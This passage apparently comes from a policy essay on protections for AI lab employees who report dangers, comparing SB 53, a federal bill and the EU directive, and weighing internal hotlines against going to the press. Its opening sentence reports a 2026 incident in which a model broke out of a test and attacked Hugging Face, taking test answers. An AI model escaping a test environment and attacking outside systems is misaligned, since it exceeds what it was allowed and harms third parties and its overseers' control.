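The first response can be checked against an incident in the summer of 2026, when a model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in advance that something like this might happen. The theft of some test answers is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have had no protection for reporting the danger unless she could argue that the same weakness might lead to something far worse.

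The federal bill would have helped her more. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Sayidali's co-author Karl Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for such laws, but their description of the standard is easy to check.

Legal protection for a report doesn't give its recipient the power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. Under SB 53, either office may pass a staff report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. When the danger reported is lawful, this may be the most useful thing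 either office can do.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks is a stronger response, because a breach can lead to a penalty. But each company writes its own framework. Staff can report a breach if their lab promised four weeks of testing and did less, but not if it promised only "appropriate" testing, so companies have a reason to promise less. Rules setting minimum standards for all companies would reduce this problem.

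The signers' objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2024 but still largely right. At least in principle, more staff can now report a danger that isn't illegal without breaking their contracts or losing legal protection, but often no official can order the company to stop.

### Substitutes or partners

If internal channels worked perfectly, staff would have much less reason to go to the press. For example, an employee who raises a concern about a test doesn't need to contact a reporter if their manager restarts it. To this extent, formal and informal routes are substitutes, so a lab that wants fewer leaks has a good reason to take reports to its hotline seriously.

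Each can also make the other work better. Suppose finishing the biological tests would cost the company $5 million in lost sales, and a news story about stopping them would cost it $50 million. If managers think there is a 5% chance of such a story, ignoring the tester has an expected cost of $2.5 million, and a company that cares only about money will launch on time. If they think the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $10 million and they will finish the tests. The tester's internal report is then more likely to succeed because she or a colleague could go to a journalist.

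A formal report can strengthen a later public statement. It gives a journalist a dated record that managers knew about the problem, and under the EU directive it can give an employee the legal right to go public if nobody acts. This is sensible because the company gets a chance to fix the problem before the press reports it. US lawmakers could adopt the same rule without protecting every leak.

Punishing people who use one route may also discourage staff from using the other. After OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, an employee unsure what the company will treat as misconduct may be as reluctant to use its hotline as to talk to an outside researcher.

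Using both routes adds a risk for the employee. If she reports the shortened tests through the hotline and a newspaper describes them a week later, her managers will suspect her first, even if a colleague was the source. If the company then dismissed her, her report would help her prove retaliation, but the company could tell the court that it dismissed her for leaking.
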